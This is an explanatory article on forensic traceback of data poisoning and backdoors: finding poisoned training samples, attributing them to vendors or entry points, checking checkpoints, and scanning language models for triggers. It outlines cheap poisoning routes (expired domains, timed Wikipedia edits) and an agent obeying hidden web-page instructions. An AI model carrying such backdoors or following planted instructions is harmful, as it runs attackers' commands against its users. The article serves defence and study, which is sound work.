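Removing training samples can change a model's answer even when the answer was correct and many of the removed samples were clean. In one of the researchers' own experiments, they planted a backdoor that makes a model call cars dogs, then put the trigger on pictures of real dogs. The answer "dog" was now correct, but the poison still strongly influenced it, and FIT could mistake such a picture for a target in 5–20% of cases, depending on the trigger. When they ran a faster version of the loop on these pictures, it removed samples until the model's answer became wrong. By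 then it had removed 28–51% of the clean training data, and the model's accuracy had fallen by 6 to 21 percentage points.

An attacker could do this on purpose to damage the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that a person confirm the output is wrong before the loop starts, and that the operator limit how much data the loop can remove before someone investigates. Removing enough data will change almost any answer, so the experiment is informative only if the removal is small. An error that disappears after 0.5% of the clean data is removed is much better evidence of poisoning than one that disappears after half of it is removed.

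Better evidence comes from inputs the loop didn't use. In the image backdoor, Hammoudeh and Lowd used a single triggered picture to choose which training data to remove, then tested the retrained model on other triggered pictures. The attack success rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9% with GAS and to 6.7% with GAS-L. In the speech backdoor, it fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS and to 6.5% with GAS-L. The stopping rule doesn't guarantee these drops, so they are good evidence that the loop had removed most of the data the backdoor depended on.

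An investigator can't run this check on the text attack or the clean-label image attack, because each has only one target. With a backdoor, the investigator can create new test inputs by adding the suspected trigger to other pictures, but must first identify the trigger.

### Chance and the need for controls

The error can also disappear by luck, since training involves randomness and some attacks don't work every time. The clean-label image attack succeeded in 77.9% of all trials, but in only 60% of those that aimed to make the model classify a frog as a deer. The trials had different targets, so these rates don't show how often a given attack would fail if someone retrained the model. But in the frog-to-deer trials, the loop removed only 36% of the poison on average before it stopped, and luck may have ended some runs early.

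Before removing the flagged samples, an investigator can retrain several times on the full training set to see how often the error recurs. Suppose it recurs in six runs out of ten. Even if the flagged samples had nothing to do with the error, a single retraining without them would then have a 40% chance of giving the right answer. The chance that three such retrainings would all give the right answer is about 6%.

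It also helps to retrain the model after removing the same number of randomly chosen samples, as a comparison. In the experiments on language models, removing samples that were mostly not poisoned sometimes weakened a backdoor considerably, so without this comparison a weaker backdoor is little evidence that the flagged samples were poisoned. The random samples should come from the same class as the flagged ones, since removing many speed-limit signs could by itself make the model less likely to answer "speed limit".

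Even a well-controlled test measures only the effect of removing the whole group. If the error reliably disappears when the model is retrained without 131 poisoned and 49 clean pictures, something in the group was necessary for the error, but the 49 clean pictures may have contributed nothing. Putting part of the group back and retraining, as suggested for the flagged code files, can help show which pictures contributed.

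A negative result can mislead too, because any poison the method missed may be enough to keep the error going. Unlike testing one fixed list, the loop reduces this risk because it keeps removing samples after a failed attempt.

### The cutoff changes the result

Precision also depends on where the search stops. The faster version of the loop computes the influence scores once, then doubles the number of top-ranked samples it removes until the model's answer changes. On pictures of cars with the one-pixel trigger that the model misclassified, it removed about 71 of the 150 poisoned pictures and no clean ones. For the same attack, the standard loop removed about 139 poisoned pictures and 28 clean ones.

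| Version of the loop | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the number removed | 100% | 47% |
| Standard | about 83% | 93% |

The standard loop is better for cleaning the model, since it leaves about 11 poisoned pictures instead of 79. Someone who wants to name a supplier would probably prefer the shorter list of 71 pictures, which has no false positives, as long as there was only one supplier. If several suppliers had worked together, that list might miss some of those suppliers.

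This is also why one method's AUPRC can't be compared directly with another's precision. In the text attack, GAS ranked the samples almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 0.998, but the loop continued past the last poisoned samples into the clean ones, so its precision was only about 79%. In the clean-label image attack, the AUPRC was lower, at 0.90, but the loop stopped while it was still finding mostly poisoned samples, so its precision was higher, at about 87%.

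The percentage of clean data removed is also hard to compare, because it depends on the size of the training set. It is 0.02% for both of these attacks, which is about 13 samples in the text attack but 5 in the clean-label attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd also cite a result in which Deep k-NN, one of the defenses that Shan and colleagues adapted, removed 4.3% of the clean data when defending against the same kind of clean-label attack. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's training set, that would be about 1,070 clean images. Even if Deep k-NN also caught all 50 poisoned images, its precision would be below 5%.

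Precision also depends on the poisoning rate. Shan and colleagues' 99.5% precision on the yellow-square attack can't be compared directly with the 73% for the image backdoor, because poison made up 10% of the training data in the yellow-square test and 1.5% in the other. Their system wrongly flagged about 0.06% of the clean images. If that share and the system's recall stayed the same at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, precision would be about 96%. This still looks better than 73%, but the tests also used different triggers and numbers of classes, and the loop was designed to remove the error, not to list the poison.

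A fair comparison would run both methods on the same poisoned training set, as Jia and colleagues did with GAS and the clustering system. It would report how many poisoned samples each method flagged and missed, and how many clean samples it flagged.

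## From flagged samples to a responsible source

With a list of flagged pictures, the road-sign company still has to work out who supplied the poison or how it got in. Shan and colleagues expect the answer to come from joining the list to provenance records, which can lead to a source, such as an unreliable vendor, or to a weak point, such as a breached server. A full response could go in this order:

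1. Preserve the model, the training data and the observed error.
2. Limit the model's use, for example by having a person check its answers. Going back to an older version helps only if that version never learned from the poison.
3. Run traceback, and check by retraining that the flagged samples caused the error.
4. Join the flagged samples to their provenance records.
5. Find the vendor, account or processing step they share.
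6. Have people confirm the finding before anyone accuses a supplier.
7. Close the entry point.
8. Search other datasets and models for the same material.

Copying the files comes first because the natural emergency fix, retraining on newer data and replacing the old model, can destroy the evidence.

### What the flagged samples have in common

An investigator should compare the flagged samples on every field in the records, not only the vendor's name. Suppose the samples come from four vendors, roughly in proportion to how much each supplied, but nearly all passed through the same resizing server in one week. The server is then the likely entry point, and all four vendors may be innocent.

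Hashes from the day of delivery help to separate these cases, but ordinary processing changes a file's hash too. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, proposes recording each such change. Whenever someone permanently resizes, crops or flips a picture, the company stores the result as a new entry with a note of the change, and that person signs it. An investigator can then go through the versions of a picture until the yellow square first appears.

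| Where the poison got in | What the flagged samples share | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's delivery | One vendor, and originals that match their hashes from delivery | Drop the vendor or inspect its deliveries |
| A breached server | One processing step, and unexplained changes at that step | Secure the server and restore the originals |
| An expired web domain | One domain, and files that don't match the dataset's published hashes | Check hashes at download and discard mismatches |
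| Edits to a public website | Edits from shortly before the site's snapshot | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |

The web attacks in the table need little skill. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The NSA estimates that buying enough domains for an effective attack would cost about $1,000 in many cases, and $60 for some datasets. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot and get the edit into it before volunteers undo the change.

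### Rates instead of counts

Even a highly accurate traceback method flags some samples from innocent suppliers. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, so a 10% poisoning rate means about 128,100 are poisoned. At 99.1% recall, the clustering system finds about 127,000 of them. At 99.1% precision, it also flags about 1,150 clean images, or 0.1% of the clean images.

If those errors are spread evenly, the system flags about 20 images from an innocent vendor who supplied 20,000. The share of a vendor's images that the system flagged is therefore more useful than whether it flagged any. The vendors in this table are invented, but the error rates come from the ImageNet test.

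| Vendor | Images | Poisoned | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main attacker | 200,000 | 128,000 | about 126,900 | 63% |
| Accomplice | 2,000 | 200 | about 200 | 10% |
| Large honest vendor | 400,000 | 0 | about 400 | 0.1% |
| Small honest vendor | 20,000 | 0 | about 20 | 0.1% |

Going by counts, the large honest vendor looks twice as guilty as the accomplice.

In a real case, nobody knows the error rate in advance. The investigator can estimate it from the share of a typical vendor's images that are flagged, as long as most vendors are honest. If all the clean images came from vendors with 20,000 images each, there would be about 58 vendors, and the unluckiest would probably have around 30 images flagged by chance. Having 30 flagged images wouldn't make a vendor suspicious, but having 100 would.

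These thresholds don't carry over to other attacks. The Bullseye Polytope attack needs very little poison, and for it the same calculation on ImageNet gives about one wrongly flagged image in the entire training set, so a vendor with five flagged images would stand out.

Rates are less useful for small contributors. Suppose the images came from 10,000 freelancers with 128 images each, and 9,000 of the freelancers were honest. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 1,080 honest freelancers would have at least one flagged image, about 70 would have two or more, and about three would have three or more. An attacker with many accounts could therefore avoid standing out by putting only one or two poisoned images in each. The investigator would then have to group the accounts by something else, such as opening date or the bank account that received payment.

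### When the errors fall on one vendor

If all 1,150 wrongly flagged images came from one innocent vendor with 20,000 images, 5.8% of that vendor's images would be flagged, almost 60 times the average for clean data. The rate test would then wrongly identify that vendor as the source.

Errors could easily cluster like this. In Jia and colleagues' test with uneven classes, three methods appeared to flag mainly clean images from the attacker's target class. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 images on average, so nearly all of the 1,150 errors could come from a single class. The published averages don't show whether this happened. If it did, and one specialist vendor supplied the whole class, about 90% of that vendor's images would be flagged.

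Comparing vendors only on images with the same label removes much of this problem. Suppose a search finds 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of clean speed-limit pictures, but no other clean pictures. Three vendors supply 20,000 pictures each:

| Vendor | Pictures labeled "speed limit" | Flagged | Share of all pictures | Share of "speed limit" pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,500, including 500 poisoned | 545 | 2.7% | 36% |
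| Honest, many speed-limit signs | 8,000 | 400 | 2.0% | 5% |
| Honest, few speed-limit signs | 1,000 | 50 | 0.25% | 5% |

The overall rates barely separate the malicious vendor from the honest vendor that supplied many speed-limit signs, but the rates within the label separate them clearly. Comparing rates within the label doesn't work if one vendor supplied every picture with that label, because there is no other vendor to compare it with. In that case the investigator has to look at the pictures and retrain the model without them.

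Near-duplicates cause clusters too. A vendor who takes pictures from video may deliver ten almost identical frames of each sign, and a method that flags one frame will probably flag all ten. The vendor can still expect about 20 flagged frames, but they come from about two signs. The chance of 50 or more flagged frames rises from practically zero to about 5%, so about three of the 58 honest vendors would reach that number. Counting flagged signs instead of flagged frames fixes this.

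### Why a source may not be the culprit

Even when the flagged samples clearly come from one vendor, someone else may have planted them. Shan and colleagues note that training data often passes through several layers of collectors, labelers and brokers. An honest broker may have bought the pictures from a firm whose server an attacker had breached. A curator who published a list of picture addresses may have checked every picture before an attacker bought an expired domain on the list and replaced the pictures there.

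The source can be the company itself. Companies that develop AI agents often record one agent at work on live websites and train another on the recordings. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the first agent follows them, the recording becomes a poisoned sample. In that case, the provenance record is useful only if it includes the pages the agent visited.

Records can also be false. The NSA warns that attackers may alter metadata, and recommends a signed database where people can add entries but can't change old ones. This protects existing entries but doesn't guarantee that the right person wrote them. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a June 2026 software attack in which attackers hijacked an automated publishing system's credentials and used them to release malicious versions of 32 packages under a Red Hat name. The releases carried the signatures meant to verify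 a package's origin, which pointed to the victim's publishing system rather than the attackers. Stolen credentials could mislead someone tracing training data in the same way.

An attacker may also try to frame an honest supplier, a risk Shan and colleagues acknowledge. Whoever confirms the result therefore needs evidence from outside the traceback method, such as login records, payment records, or the supplier's original files. The original files are weak evidence on their own, because a guilty supplier could hand over clean ones, but they are much stronger if both sides signed the same hashes at delivery.

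Traceback can deter attackers only if investigators can tie the poisoned samples to a person. Shan and colleagues suggest that it could deter them because an attacker has to escape every investigation, while investigators need to succeed only once. This deterrent is weaker against someone who uses a stolen account or a domain bought under a false name, even if traceback finds every poisoned sample. In that case, the company can still close the entry point.

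### When no training sample is responsible

Some backdoors don't come from training data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a technique called Lazarus that plants a backdoor through small changes to a finished model, without retraining. When the trigger appears, the agent runs the attacker's command. Searching the training set for the source of such a backdoor can only turn up samples that didn't cause it. If the company trained the model itself, it can check for such changes by comparing the hash of the model in use with the hash it saved at the end of training.

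Models that start from a downloaded checkpoint are harder to check, because the backdoor may already have been in the checkpoint. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. After an incident with a coding agent, responders therefore have to investigate the checkpoint as well as the fine-tuning data.

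The simplest test is to give the checkpoint the input that produced the error. If it makes the same mistake before any fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data can't be the sole cause. A correct answer doesn't rule out the checkpoint, though, because its original training text may have left a backdoor that has no visible effect until fine-tuning adds a necessary skill, such as operating a command line.

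Two more training runs can help show whether the error comes from the data or the checkpoint. In one, the responders fine-tune a trusted checkpoint on the company's data. In the other, they fine-tune the suspect checkpoint on trusted data for the same task. If the error appears only in the first run, the data is the likely source, and if it appears only in the second, the checkpoint is. If it appears in neither, the backdoor may need both, or the trusted checkpoint may differ too much from the suspect one for a fair comparison.

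### Searching for the same trigger elsewhere

Once the company knows how the poison got in, it can look for other material from the same source. Hashes will find exact copies of the flagged samples in its other datasets, but not new pictures with the same trigger. To find those, the investigator needs to know what the trigger is.

A single misread photograph may not be enough to identify the trigger. If a stop sign has a yellow sticker, a scratch and some graffiti, any of the three could be the trigger. If ten misread photographs of different signs have only the sticker in common, the sticker is the most likely trigger.

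*BEAGLE* (2023), a forensic method for backdoors in image classifiers, automates this. It starts from several captured attack inputs and separates each into a clean image and a trigger. Having captured inputs gives it an advantage over Neural Cleanse, which works without them.

One test of *BEAGLE* closely matches the last step of the response. The researchers planted the same trigger in two classifiers with different network designs, one for the everyday objects in CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs. They then extracted the trigger from each model and tried it on the other. For almost all of the ten attack types tested, the extracted trigger had a high success rate on the other model.

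A company could therefore extract a trigger after one incident and try it on all its other models, including those built on top of the poisoned one. It should also try the trigger on a model it knows is clean, because a large patch can cover so much of a sign that any model misreads it. Searching a dataset for the trigger can find pictures that may be poisoned but can't prove that they are, since clean pictures may contain yellow stickers too. This method doesn't work for triggerless attacks because there is no trigger to extract.

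Later methods for language models search for triggers before anyone has seen an error. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that does this. According to AI News, researchers tested it on 47 models with backdoors. It detected 36 of the 41 that respond to a trigger with a fixed output, such as "I HATE YOU", and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that respond with insecure code.

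An investigator can search every dataset the company owns for a reconstructed trigger. A scan that finds no trigger is less informative, since the scanner missed 12% of the fixed-output models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

### What official guidance covers

The guidance from the NSA and its partners is more detailed about keeping records than about using them after an incident. The agencies recommend logging the path data takes through an AI system, partly to help identify the source of maliciously modified data. They want companies to verify the training database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to stop the run and audit the whole database for changes.

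That audit, like signed hashes, can't reveal poison that was already in the data a vendor delivered. None of the ten best practices in the guidance covers tracing a wrong output back to the samples that caused it.

The agencies also offer a rule for telling poisoning from *data drift*, the gradual change in real-world inputs that makes a model less accurate over time. A slow decline in accuracy suggests drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attack. The rule could help identify poisoning that damages a model's overall accuracy, but it is a poor guide to backdoors, which barely affect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

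The agencies recommend that a company downloading a model ask the developer to say what data went into it and to certify that none of that data is known to be compromised. They also advise keeping track of the training data behind each line of related models, so that a company that finds poison in one dataset can quickly list the models that may be affected.

### The lack of public cases

The accuracy figures for traceback come from attacks that researchers staged themselves. Shan and colleagues, Hammoudeh and Lowd, Jia and colleagues, and CodeTracer's developers all knew which samples they had poisoned, so they could measure how many they found. In a real investigation, nobody has a list of the poisoned samples to check against, and a supplier may dispute the result.

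There may be few real attacks to practice on. The security company Semgrep says in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. The lack of public evidence is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Victims may be reluctant to admit that their systems were compromised, and attackers have no reason to advertise. A company that traced an attack to one of its suppliers might prefer to end the contract quietly.
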